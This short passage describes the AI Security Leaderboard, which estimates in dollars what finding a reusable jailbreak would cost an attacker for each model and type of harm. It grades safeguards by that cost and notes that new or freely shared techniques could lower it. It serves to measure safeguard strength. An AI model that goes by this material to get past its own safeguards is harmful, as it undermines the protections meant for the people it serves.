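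*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort in dollars, estimating what it would cost an attacker to find a reusable jailbreak for each model and type of harm. It calls a safeguard weak if the cost is below $500 and strong if it is above $5,000. A developer could put this figure into an uplift model and update it whenever the price changed. The estimate assumes that the attacker works through a fixed list of known techniques, so a new technique, or one that someone shares for free, could make the real price much lower.
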